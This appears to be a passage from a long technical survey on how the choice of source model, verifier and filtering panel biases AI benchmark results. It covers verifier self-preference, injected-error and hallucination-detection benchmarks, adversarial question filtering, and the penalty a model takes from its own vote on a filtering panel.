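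None of these results shows whether two models that fail the same item make the same kind of mistake. Multiple-choice tests are especially poor evidence of this, because different mistakes can lead to the same wrong option, as with models W and Z in the first example. Two models may also choose different wrong options after making the same mistake early in their reasoning. Free-form answers can reveal more differences, but only if someone records how each answer went wrong.

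Priyanshu and colleagues did so in their study of vulnerable software projects. Qwen3.5-122B and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded so rarely that, even if they never succeeded on the same task, they must have failed together in at least 89% of attempts, giving an overlap of at least 0.89. Such a high overlap is almost inevitable at these failure rates and reveals little about the models. Their failure profiles are very different, and a verifier would have to detect quite different errors in their outputs, even though the models look nearly interchangeable when only right and wrong results are kept.

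## How errors from a single model distort tests of verifiers

When every error in a benchmark comes from one model, that model's failure profile can determine which verifier scores higher. Suppose a builder compares two verifiers on errors by models A and B from the chi-squared example. A mostly miscalculates, while B more often gets the format wrong. The first verifier is good at catching miscalculations, and the second is good at catching format errors.

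| Error type | Share of A's errors | Share of B's errors | Verifier 1 catches | Verifier 2 catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 60% | 30% | 90% | 70% |
| Misreading | 25% | 25% | 70% | 70% |
| Format | 15% | 45% | 40% | 80% |

Out of 100 errors by A, verifier 1 would on average catch 54 of the 60 miscalculations, 17.5 of the 25 misreadings and 6 of the 15 format errors, or 77.5 in all. The same calculation gives the other scores.

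| Source of the errors | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 77.5% | 71.5% |
| B only | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| A and B equally | 70% | 73% |

Verifier 1 wins by 6 points on A's errors and loses by 12 on B's. It also loses on an equal mixture, and would win only if more than two-thirds of the errors came from A. Collecting more errors from A alone would not help. With ten thousand of them, a reader could be almost certain that verifier 1 is better at catching A's errors, but it would still be the worse choice for checking B's outputs.

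Let $p_i$ be the share of errors that are of type $i$, and $d_i$ verifier 1's lead on that type, which is 20, 0 and −40 points for the three types here. Its overall lead is then $L = \sum_i p_i d_i$. If one verifier were better on every type, it would win whatever the source. The ranking can therefore reverse only if the source models have different profiles and each verifier is better at something. The total variation distance between the profiles limits how far the lead can move:

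$$|L_A - L_B| \le TV \times (d_{\max} - d_{\min}).$$

In this example the limit is 0.30 × 60 = 18 points, and the lead moves by the full 18, from +6 to −12. If the profiles were only 0.10 apart, like those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the TLA+ study, the lead could move by at most 6 points.

The example counts only the errors caught, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 100%. Real tests must also include correct outputs. The example also assumes that a verifier catches a given type of error equally often whichever model made it, but experiments that vary the source model give reason to doubt that.

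### Errors by stronger models

The contrast between Llama and Qwen solutions described in the first section comes from a much larger experiment in *Variation in Verification*. Fourteen open-weight models and GPT-4o each attempted 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, 64 times per problem. Each model then checked solutions from all 15 without seeing the answer key. The verifiers received eight solutions per model and problem, four right and four wrong where possible, so that weak models would not supply more wrong solutions than strong ones.

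As the source models got stronger, verifiers rejected a much smaller share of the wrong solutions and accepted only slightly more of the right ones. The share of wrong solutions they rejected had no consistent relation to a problem's difficulty, which mostly affected how well they recognized correct solutions. The drop in rejections is therefore unlikely to be due to strong models failing mainly on hard problems. This supports the paper's explanation that weak models' mistakes are easier to spot.

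A strong source model can obscure the ranking of verifiers because it can shrink the gaps between their scores, not just lower every score by the same amount. Filtering strong models' solutions through GPT-4o raised the share of correct answers no more than filtering them through the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much. A benchmark drawn only from a strong model could therefore make two verifiers look equally good when one is clearly better at catching weaker models' errors.

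### Errors by the verifier itself

Source models are often among the verifiers that people want to test, and natural errors put them at a disadvantage. The most direct evidence comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows. Six vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, answered questions from five datasets. Each model then checked all six models' wrong answers in a new session, with the same prompt and without being told which model had written them.

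Comparing raw acceptance rates would be misleading, because some verifiers accept nearly everything and some models' wrong answers sound plausible to every verifier. Jin and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a type of regression, to separate these influences. In outline, it describes the odds that verifier $v$ accepts a wrong answer by model $g$ as

$$\log \frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = a_v + b_g + s_v\,[v=g].$$

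The term $a_v$ measures the verifier's general tendency to accept wrong answers, and $b_g$ measures how likely verifiers in general are to accept $g$'s wrong answers. The last term applies only when a model checks its own answer. If $s_v$ is zero, the verifier treats its own errors like any other model's. The odds ratio $e^{s_v}$ is the factor by which the odds of acceptance change when the error is the verifier's own.

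All six verifiers were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53 (p < 0.001 for each, after correcting for testing six models). A verifier that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70% of its own at the lowest of these ratios and 90% at the highest. On a benchmark made entirely of its own errors, it would catch between 10% and 30%, while an equally capable verifier that made none of those errors would catch 50%. If its own errors made up only a sixth of the benchmark, the gap would be about 3 to 7 percentage points.

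The likely reason is that the verifiers check an answer largely by answering the question again. When Jin and colleagues gave a model the image and question without its earlier wrong answer, it repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. This can happen even if the model doesn't recognize its own writing. A judge that grades other models against its own answers has the same weakness, which is why shared errors inflated scores in the leaderboard study by Kim and colleagues.

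A further experiment by Jin and colleagues supports this explanation. Each model produced a rival answer and described a visual feature that would distinguish it from the original. In a new session, the model looked for that feature without seeing either answer, and its observation decided between them. On average, this reduced the acceptance of wrong answers from about 73% with ordinary checking to 39.5%. Balanced accuracy rose from 55.5% to 61.2%, so the models were not merely rejecting more answers overall.

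The size of the own-error effect may not carry over to other settings. The models tested were fairly small, and with ordinary checking their balanced accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Medical images also seem especially hard, since five models accepted wrong answers on them at rates 22 to 34 percentage points higher than on everyday images. A verifier has a better chance of noticing its own mistake when checking is a different operation from solving. For example, it can test a proposed root of an equation by substituting it, without repeating the steps that produced it.

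Still, the experiment gives benchmark builders a reason to be careful when they test a model on its own outputs. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote many of the faulty olympiad solutions that Pandit and colleagues collected, so its score as a verifier on that benchmark could understate its ability to check other models' proofs.

### Injected errors can favor their source

When errors are injected, the source model can instead have an advantage. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models as judges of conversations in which an assistant answers questions about a document. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations in pairs, with instructions to put a single flaw in one turn of the worse conversation. The seven types of flaw included refusing to answer a question that the document answers and contradicting an earlier statement. To get credit, a judge had to pick the better conversation and name both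 the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

GPT-5.5 also checked its own work, discarding pairs in which the flaw was missing, appeared in the wrong turn or came with other faults. After further filtering, 652 of the 1,200 pairs remained.

Tang and colleagues gave ratings to judges and pairs alike, on the Elo scale familiar from chess. A judge with rating $R_j$ succeeds on a pair with rating $R_q$ with probability

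$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_q-R_j)/400}}.$$

A judge is right half the time on a pair whose rating equals its own. Raising the judge's rating by 200 points roughly triples its odds of being right on any given pair.

GPT-5.5, which had written the test, came second in this ranking. To see how much writing the test had helped its rank, Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write a smaller set of pairs from the same documents with the same prompts, then ranked the judges again.

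| | Pairs by GPT-5.5 | Pairs by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs used for the ranking | 652 | 107 |
| Rank of Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 |
| Rank of GPT-5.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Rank of Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 3 |

The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order. Their two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.979 and a Kendall correlation of 0.906, meaning that only 8 of their 171 pairs swapped places. Among all 21 judges, 20 pairs swapped, and the other 12 all involved GPT-5.5 or Opus.

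The new ranks are less certain than the old ones, because 107 pairs give error margins about two and a half times as wide as 652 do. On the original scale, Opus would have needed about 200 more points to come third, which is probably too many to be chance. GPT-5.5 would have needed to lose between 170 and 200 points to fall to seventh, which is closer to the margin of error. But both models moved in the direction we would expect if models do better on pairs they wrote. The fairest rank for each is therefore the one it got on the other's pairs, seventh for GPT-5.5 and eleventh for Opus.

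When the source model is also tested as a verifier, natural errors put it at a disadvantage and injected errors give it an advantage. A natural error comes from something the model gets wrong, and it will often get the same thing wrong when it checks. A model that injects an error starts from the correct content and follows instructions that specify the flaw, so the error need not lie in one of its blind spots. It may also recognize the flaw more easily than other judges do. For example, if GPT-5.5 writes an evasive answer to fit its own idea of evasion, it will probably label that answer evasive when it acts as a judge.

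GPT-5.5 also checked the pairs, which could add to the advantage because any flaw it did not recognize never entered the benchmark. Tang and colleagues did not separate these possible causes. Their judges also had to name the flaw, and a model's own definitions would matter less if judges only had to choose the better conversation.

The checks also changed the mix of flaws. GPT-5.5 wrote 174 pairs in which the worse conversation contained a disorganized answer, but only 30 passed all the filters, compared with 140 of the 171 pairs with an unnecessary refusal. A refusal is easy to confirm, but the checker often found a disorganized answer clear enough because it contains the same facts as a clear one and only buries the main point. The mix affects scores because the types differ greatly in difficulty. Pairs in which the assistant should have asked for clarification had a median rating of 1525,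 while those with an invented answer had a median of 849.

The types of flaw matter a lot, yet a new source model hardly affected the other judges. This is probably because the instructions largely fixed the failure profile. GPT-5.5 and Opus both had to produce the same seven flaws, chosen at random, whatever mistakes they would make on their own. The reversal in the example of models A and B requires different profiles, and profiles can differ less in a benchmark of injected errors.

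### Swapping the model that injects the errors

Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence with *HalluPeer*, a second benchmark of injected errors. They had Qwen3-32B insert false claims, such as wrong numbers, exaggerations and misattributed statements, into human-written reviews of machine learning papers. They trained detectors on these reviews, then tested them on reviews that Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B had altered under the same instructions.

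The detectors' F1 score combines the share of false claims they found with the share of their alarms that were right, with 1 being perfect. It fell by an average of 0.01 to 0.02 when Mistral rather than Qwen inserted the errors, and did not fall with Llama. Scores for naming the type of error changed slightly more, but usually by no more than 0.05. Lin and colleagues conclude that the detectors had not merely learned to spot Qwen's habits of wording.

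That is reassuring for builders who inject errors, but Lin and colleagues measured how stable the detectors' scores were, not whether a new source would change the ranking of competing verifiers. Their other results suggest that verifiers differ in their strengths, which is one of the two conditions for a reversal in ranking. When models had to name the type of error in a sentence, Mistral-Small-3.1 did better than GPT-5.2 on facts wrongly joined together (an F1 of 0.38 against 0.12), while GPT-5.2 did better on exaggerations (0.15 against 0.07).

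Natural errors were a harder test. Lin and colleagues checked 1,161 unaltered reviews by hand and found 20 false claims by reviewers. Their best detector, trained only on injected errors, caught all 20 but had a false alarm rate of 22.1%, which would be about 250 reviews. Some false alarms occurred because reviewers sometimes quote an exaggerated claim from the paper, and the detector flags the reviewer for it. The perfect catch rate is also uncertain because there were so few real errors. A detector that catches 86% of such errors would still find all 20 about once in 20 tries.

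A source model can also influence an injected-error benchmark when it approves items. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer when the documents they receive are contradictory, incomplete or otherwise inadequate. Several models planted such defects in answerable questions and their documents. The same models then checked every draft item against seven criteria, including whether the defect had the requested type and strength.

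On one of the two datasets, the models approved 91.0% of their own items, compared with 82.1% when they checked one another's. The comparison matched items by original question and type of defect, so the gap did not arise because the models chose easier defects for themselves. Claude 4 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, with an approval rate of 75.7% for its own items and 97.3% in the cross-checks.

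These figures concern whether an item is a good test, and Muhamed and colleagues did not have an independent verdict on every draft. A model might approve more of its own items because it overlooks their faults, or because it wrote them to fit its own interpretation of the criteria. The models clearly interpreted the criteria differently, since some checkers agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict (kappa as low as 0.061). In either case, a model that both writes and approves items will fill a benchmark with its own idea of a good item, as GPT-5.5 could have done in *RankJudge*. Muhamed and colleagues kept only the items that every model approved.

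### Detectors that read text and detectors that read activations

Hallucination detectors seem to offer another way to test whether models fail differently. If a detector trained on one model's hallucinations fails on another's, the hallucinations themselves might be different, but whether that follows depends on what information the detector uses. Some detectors, such as those in *HalluPeer*, use only the text. Others, such as the probes that Gorbett and colleagues trained, use a model's activations, which are the lists of numbers it computes for each token.

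In a pilot test for *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried three kinds of activation-based detector on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B. They trained each detector on one model's activations as it answered questions, then tested it on another model's activations using questions from the same collection. The detectors worked well on the model they were trained on but did little better than guessing on the other two.

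Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the models' activations. The three models' activations are lists of equal length, but the thousandth number in Llama's list has no particular relation to the thousandth in Qwen's. A detector that has learned which numbers matter in Llama therefore uses the wrong ones when applied to Qwen, even if both models have invented the same date. So the failure does not show that the three models hallucinate in different ways.

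Their later results support this. They built a detector that uses the relations among activations at different layers and positions, which are more alike across models than the raw activation values are, then trained it on two model families and tested it on a third. For the Llama and Qwen models, its average AUC was between 0.79 and 0.83, while the older detectors stayed close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The hallucinations were the same for both kinds of detector, so most of the poor transfer must have come from how the older ones used the activations.

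A fairer test of whether failures differ between models uses the same model to process every text and changes only the text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this with five models from four families. They trained a probe on each model to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details in that model's own long answers. To test the Llama probe on Qwen's answers, for instance, they fed Qwen's text into Llama and applied the probe to Llama's activations.

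| | *CHORD* pilot | Obeso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the text | Changes | Changes |
| Model whose activations the detector reads | Changes | Stays the same |
| Result on another model's text | Close to guessing | AUC typically within 0.02–0.04 of the same-model score |

The probes transferred well across the models' outputs, which suggests that a given model represents invented details similarly whichever of these models wrote them. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama 3.1 8B's answers as when trained on Mistral's own, with AUCs differing by no more than 0.02.

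Probes on larger models did better on every model's text, and every probe did worse on text by larger models. The second finding resembles the result with mathematical solutions, but Obeso and colleagues suggest a different reason for it. Large models may state true facts that smaller models have not learned, and probes on the smaller models therefore flag those facts. Because probes on larger models did better whichever model wrote the text, the choice of source would have affected the probes' scores more than their ranking.

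The test covers only invented details, one broad type of failure, so it cannot show whether models differ in their mix of failure types. The labels are also imperfect. Claude 4 Sonnet assigned them using web searches, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a separate trial with known errors planted in Wikipedia passages, the labelling method found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. Any false detail the method missed in the test answers would count as true for every probe.

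Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, a larger drop than changing the model that wrote the text typically caused. Text-based detectors can also do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Lin and colleagues tried four ready-made detectors designed for other kinds of documents. On one set of peer reviews, the detectors were right about whether a review contained a false claim only 51% or 52% of the time, when guessing would get about half right.

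To include activation-based detectors in a benchmark, a builder can store the source models' text and run it through each detector's own model, as Obeso and colleagues did. This tests all the detectors on the same errors. If each detector instead had to use the activations of whichever model wrote the text, the benchmark would mainly measure how well the detectors handle unfamiliar activations.

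## What happens when models decide which questions a benchmark keeps

Builders usually use models to filter a benchmark's questions because of saturation, where the best models' scores bunch together near the top. By mid-2024 most leading models scored 86% or 87% on MMLU, and GPT-4o was only one point ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) removed easy questions, added harder ones and gave most questions ten options instead of four. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by nine points on the new test.

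A question that every model gets right adds the same amount to every score, so dropping it cannot change a ranking. But most filters also drop questions that only some models get right, so the remaining questions depend on which models the builders used.

### Filtering old questions and writing new ones

Some builders filter an existing set of questions. Wang and colleagues removed 5,886 MMLU questions based on the answers of their eight small models: four from the Llama-2 line, two Yi models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. *LIME* (2024), a collection of questions about images, dropped a question if six of its ten models solved it. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, used only two models, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and left out the multiple-choice questions that both got right.

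Other benchmark builders ask people to write questions that a model gets wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard questions, tested each submitted question on a panel of models that included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Exact-answer questions qualified only if every model failed. One model was allowed to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since it might have guessed.

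The panel members therefore scored zero on the exact-answer questions during screening. They do a little better on a second attempt because their answers vary. A model that solves a question three times in ten will usually fail it during screening, and the question can then enter the exam. Newer models were not used to screen the questions. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 45.6% of 513 of the exam's questions correctly, with Gemini 3.1 Pro checking its answers. Much of the improvement over the older models must be real, but screening also made the older models' scores artificially low.

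*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to whole tasks, making each one harder until two Gemini models both scored below 70%. One task was to find the truth value of a logical expression. Making the expression longer had no effect, because the model wrote it out as a line of Python. The researchers then replaced some of the "True" terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python cannot evaluate.

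Kazemi and colleagues point out that a reference model that did not use code might have failed the longer expressions. They would then have stopped making the task harder, leaving it too easy for any model that does use code. They also warn that comparing the reference models with others may be unfair. The Gemini reasoning model they used as a reference scored 20.2% overall, compared with 44.8% for o3-mini, and the scores do not show how much of that gap comes from building the tasks to be hard for the reference models.

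### Filtering against a single model

*Adversarial filtering* removes questions that are easy for a chosen model, called the *adversary*. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of adversary matters, using 18 models of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa, and four datasets. Two of the datasets test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and two test common sense with multiple-choice questions.

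The filter uses the adversary's internal representation of each question, which is a list of numbers, rather than the adversary's answers. It trains many simple classifiers on random samples of these lists and removes a question if enough of the classifiers answer it correctly. It repeats this process on the remaining questions until a round removes only a few.

Filtering with stronger adversaries left questions that were harder for all the models. On one of the sentence-pair datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest adversaries, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give 33%.

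The models' ranking also changed from one adversary to the next, and the strongest adversaries distorted it greatly on the sentence-pair datasets. Some of this is probably noise, since a few lucky answers can move a model several places when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%. But noise would move models up as often as down, and Phang and colleagues found that a tested model usually fell several places, and never rose, when it came from the same pretrained base as the adversary.

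The same effect may also occur when people write the questions. In two rounds of the ANLI dataset, contributors tried to fool RoBERTa-Large. Most of the models that Phang and colleagues tested on those rounds scored near chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it. Only two of the 18 models had served as targets, so the evidence is weaker than for filtering.

### Filters collect faulty questions

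Phang and colleagues also found that the stronger the adversary, the less the original annotators agreed on the questions that remained. Five people had labelled each sentence pair when the datasets were made. Questions with low agreement may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

A correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so filters that remove questions models get right tend to keep questions with wrong keys. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key and that a filter removes 90% of the other 980. If the models never match a wrong key, all 20 faulty questions stay along with 98 sound ones, and the faulty share rises from 2% to about 17%.

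Real benchmarks can contain many faulty questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, in which 16 reference answers proved incorrect or physically impossible. For *DatBench* (2026), a judge model examined 693 chart questions that every tested model had failed and rejected 335 as ambiguous, mislabelled or unreadable at the resolution given. The judge removed far fewer questions from most of the other datasets in that study, so the problem varies a lot with the source of the questions.

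Benchmark builders can limit the damage by reviewing the questions that models fail. In *LIME*, GPT-4V checked the questions that no model had solved, and a person then checked the ones GPT-4V approved. Wang and colleagues had experts review MMLU-Pro after filtering it, and the experts found 350 wrong answers among the questions from the original MMLU.

### Why a panel member's own vote cannot help it

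Phang and colleagues filtered with one adversary at a time, whereas many benchmark builders now use a panel of models. Li's November 2026 study, which the first section drew on, showed that if the same answers are used for voting and scoring, a model's vote can lower its own score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

A panel of three models is enough to show why. The benchmark keeps a question if fewer than two of models A, B and C answer it correctly. Model U is not on the panel but could replace A.

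| Question | B | C | A | U | If A votes | If U votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | goes | goes |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | right | right | stays | stays |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | stays | stays |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | wrong | goes | stays |
| 5 | wrong | right | wrong | right | stays | goes |
| 6 | right | wrong | right | right | goes | goes |
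| 7 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | stays | stays |

A and U each answer four of the seven questions correctly. If A votes, questions 2, 3, 5 and 7 stay, and A scores 25% on them while U scores 50%. If U votes, questions 2, 3, 4 and 7 stay, and A scores 50% while U scores 25%.

Whether the panel includes A or U matters only for questions 4 and 5, where B and C are split and A and U differ. If A is on the panel, its answer decides whether each question stays. Question 4 is removed because A's correct answer pushes it over the limit, while question 5 stays because A got it wrong.

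For the general case, let $n$ be the number of questions that stay when A votes. Let $e$ be the number that stay only if A votes, all of which A failed, and $l$ the number that stay only if U votes, all of which A solved. If A scores $s_A$ when it votes and $s_U$ when U votes in its place, then

$$s_U - s_A = \frac{e\,s_U + l\,(1-s_U)}{n}.$$

In the example, $e$ and $l$ are both 1, $n$ is 4 and $s_U$ is 0.5, so A loses 0.25. No term on the right-hand side can be negative, whatever the panel, threshold or questions. The proof depends on scoring the same answers that were used in the vote. If A takes the test again, it may get question 5 right, and the formula no longer determines whether A loses or gains.

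### How large the penalty is

To measure the penalty, Li drew random panels from models that already had public results on either BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 programming tasks, or MMLU. Li scored each tested member twice, once with an outside model replacing it on the panel and once with the same outside model replacing another member. Both replacements change the panel, so most of the difference between the two scores should come from the member's own vote.

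A model on an eight-model panel lost 4.07 percentage points on BigCodeBench and 6.48 on MMLU, enough to rank it behind several models of the same ability. The penalty shrank as the panels grew, to 0.39 points with 96 models on BigCodeBench and 1.03 with 64 on MMLU.

On BigCodeBench, the penalty was roughly inversely proportional to the size of the panel. This makes sense if the questions vary widely in difficulty. The number of models that solve a question can take nine values with a panel of eight and 97 with a panel of 96, so the larger panel leaves far fewer questions whose inclusion depends on one vote. On MMLU, the penalty fell more slowly as the panel grew.

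A member can also lose points through the votes of other models from its line, and this part of the penalty did not shrink in the same way. When Li replaced a member and all the panel models from its line, the penalty on MMLU with 64 models was about 1.7 points, compared with 1.03 for the member's vote alone. A large random panel contains more models from any one line, so more of the votes come from the member's line even though its own vote matters less.

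### Answers and models that never voted

The model answers used to choose a benchmark's questions are rarely the ones that people later compare. The panel of models that filtered MMLU-Pro answered questions with four options, but published scores come from questions with up to ten. Li could test this kind of change because BigCodeBench presents each task both as a detailed description inside the code and as a shorter request in ordinary language.

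Li had panels of eight models vote on which questions to keep, using their answers to the detailed descriptions, and then scored the members on those answers and on their answers in a second format. Members lost 4.05 points on the answers used for voting and 1.24 on the others. Scores for models outside the panel hardly changed, so a general shift in difficulty does not explain the loss. Across panels of 4 to 64 models, and with the two formats swapped, the penalty on the second format was always about a third of the penalty on the first. Scoring models on a fresh run therefore removes most of the penalty, presumably because many failures are specific to one wording or one attempt, but it does not remove the part caused by failures that a model repeats.

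Related models tend to fail on the same items, so the questions a panel keeps could also lower the scores of related models outside it. Li compared pairs of eight-model panels. One panel in each pair included four models from a single family, such as Qwen or Mistral. The other replaced three of those four with models from other families that had similar pass rates. Models from that family that were on neither panel scored 0.66 points lower on the first panel's questions than on the second's, relative to unrelated models of similar ability (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80).

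Li detected the disadvantage in all of the seven lines except Mistral. The disadvantage is small and would matter only when comparing models that are almost tied. Only the Qwen line was large enough for a trial with 16 models on the panel. The estimate in that trial was 0.40 points, which could have been due to chance.

### The panel behind MMLU-Pro

The voting rule made the MMLU-Pro panel even more lopsided than it looks. MMLU-Pro removed a question only if more than four of the panel's eight models answered it correctly. Four of the eight were Llama-2 models, so any question that all four failed stayed in the benchmark, even if the other four models all answered it correctly.

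Li matched MMLU-Pro's text against the original MMLU and found that 6,580 of the 14,042 questions had been kept. Public MMLU results exist for five of the eight models that voted on which questions to keep. On the kept questions, these five scored 1.68 points lower than expected for models with the same overall accuracy. Li also formed 53,130 groups of five from comparable models that had not voted, and none had a shortfall that large.

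| Panel member | Points lost on the surviving questions |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 5.36 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.02 |
| Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B | about 1 each |
| Yi-6B | −1.06 (a gain) |

On MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, which includes the extra options, the estimated penalty was almost the same, 1.57 points for six members. But about one in seven groups of models that had not voted showed a penalty at least as large, so this second figure is weak evidence.

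Li then checked whether the models' ranking had changed. In the next table, a pair of models has changed order if one scored higher on the full MMLU and the other scored higher on the surviving questions. The last two columns show how many pairs would change order on random selections of the same number of questions. "Unrelated" models did not vote and are not descended from a model that did.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Changed order | Random, same subjects | Random, same subjects, difficulty and answer letters |
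|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated models | 1,191 | 113 | 6–19 | 46–63 |
| Two unrelated models, both above 30% | 241 | 3 | 0–4 | 1–5 |
| Panel member and unrelated model | 350 | 28 | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Llama-2-7B descendant and unrelated model | 770 | 315 | 1–9 | 34–44 |

Far more pairs of models changed order than random selection would explain. Nearly all of the excess comes from two sources, one of which is that many of the unrelated models were close to guessing. The 31 that scored below 40% on all of MMLU scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the surviving questions, where guessing gives 25%, so their order there means little. When both models in a pair scored above 30%, no more pairs changed order than with random questions.

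The other source is the many models that developers have built on Llama-2. Pairs of a Llama-2-7B descendant and an unrelated model changed order 41% of the time. Li's strictest test counts a reversal only when one model is reliably ahead on the full set and the other is reliably ahead on the surviving questions. It found 36 reversals among 154 models, and in all 36 the model that dropped behind came from the Llama-2 line.

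The data do not establish that the panel caused these reversals. The panel's votes are not public, and the experts who reviewed MMLU-Pro after the filter also removed questions, so nobody outside the project can tell which questions were removed at which stage. The random selections were also slightly easier than the questions that survived, even after Li had matched them for difficulty.

Filtering does not always disturb a ranking this much. BigCodeBench-Hard contains 148 tasks, chosen partly because fewer than half of a panel of models could solve them. Li found that 935 of 11,628 pairs of models changed order on it, within the range for random sets of 148 tasks (615 to 975), and that none of the reversals passed the strict test.

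### Filtering out questions that give themselves away

Other filters remove multiple-choice items that a model can answer without reading the question, because such items are poor tests. Benchmark builders show a model only the options and drop the items it still gets right. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, asked whether a filter built with one model works for others.

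The material was a bank of 11,990 four-option questions for candidates to Ukraine's appeal courts. In one question, about what a child under 14 may do independently, the right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions" and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first is a phrase from the civil code, so someone who knows the code could pick it without seeing the question.

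Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options of each question eight times, in random orders. Haiku was right 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It got 1,419 questions right all eight times, while the number expected by chance is less than one. Ovcharov dropped every question that Haiku answered correctly at least five times, and a small number with too few readable replies, which left 8,128 questions.

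Haiku then scored 20.4% on the remaining items with the question text hidden, which is worse than random guessing. But GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on them and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%.

Differences between the models' scores could come from a preference for certain answer letters. The correct option is A in 29% of the remaining questions, and Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time, which could explain its score of 29.2%. Before comparing models, Ovcharov therefore calculated what each would score from its letter preferences alone and subtracted that from its actual score.

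| Model | Score without the question | Expected from habit | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

The other models that Ovcharov tested had excesses of about three points or less. The bank has been public since July 2024, so the strong models might have memorized it. Ovcharov checked by hiding one wrong option and asking models to reproduce it. Gemini reproduced the option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, but it was no better at answering those questions blind than the other questions. Memorization therefore does not seem to explain the result.

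The questions Haiku removed were faulty. On a sample of them, eleven of twelve other models scored between 51.8% and 78.9% without seeing the question. But the filter missed clues that only models stronger than Haiku could use.

The filter also worked best on models that answer like Haiku. Ovcharov measured how often each model chose the same option as Haiku, and how much lower its blind score was on the kept questions than on the removed ones. The two measures had a correlation of 0.58 among the eleven models that read the options. GPT-5.6 agreed with Haiku least often of these eleven and had the smallest drop in score. Phang and colleagues saw the same effect in models with a shared base, but the models here come from different companies.

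*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) applies a similar filter to QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. Three screening models answer each question without the passage, and the question is removed if at least two get it right. This removed 49.7% of the questions, whereas guessing would remove 15.6%. The filter is bound to lower the screening models' own no-passage scores on the remaining questions, so the paper reports results for eight other models, which avoids the own-vote penalty. But all three screening models come from Google, so this precaution would not protect another Google model that shares their weaknesses.

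### A filter that could favor its panel

A filter can also keep the questions on which models behave *well*, which might raise the scores of the models on the filtering panel. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built *JMedEthicBench* to test whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. They ran five models, one each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, on 3,350 harmful questions and kept the 1,935 that at least two of the models refused to answer.

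Liu and colleagues turned the questions into conversations that gradually lead up to the harmful request, and they mostly tested different versions of the models. If the scores had come from the same answers as the panel's votes, Li's algebra would apply in reverse, and a member's vote could never lower its own score. Because they did not, whether the filter helped the panel's families has to be measured. Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the five families with three from outside, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2, on a safety scale from 1 to 10.

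| Family | Models | Mean safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Outside the panel | 3 | 6.17 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |

Two families on the panel scored well above the models outside it and two scored below them, and the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude and GPT models are simply safer. That is plausible, because a filter that strongly favored its panel would probably have raised the scores of all five families.

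But with only three outside models, the test could easily miss a moderate bias. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points, so the advantage could be large. The comparison also mixes the effect of the filter with real differences in safety. Rebuilding the question set without one family's votes would better separate the two.

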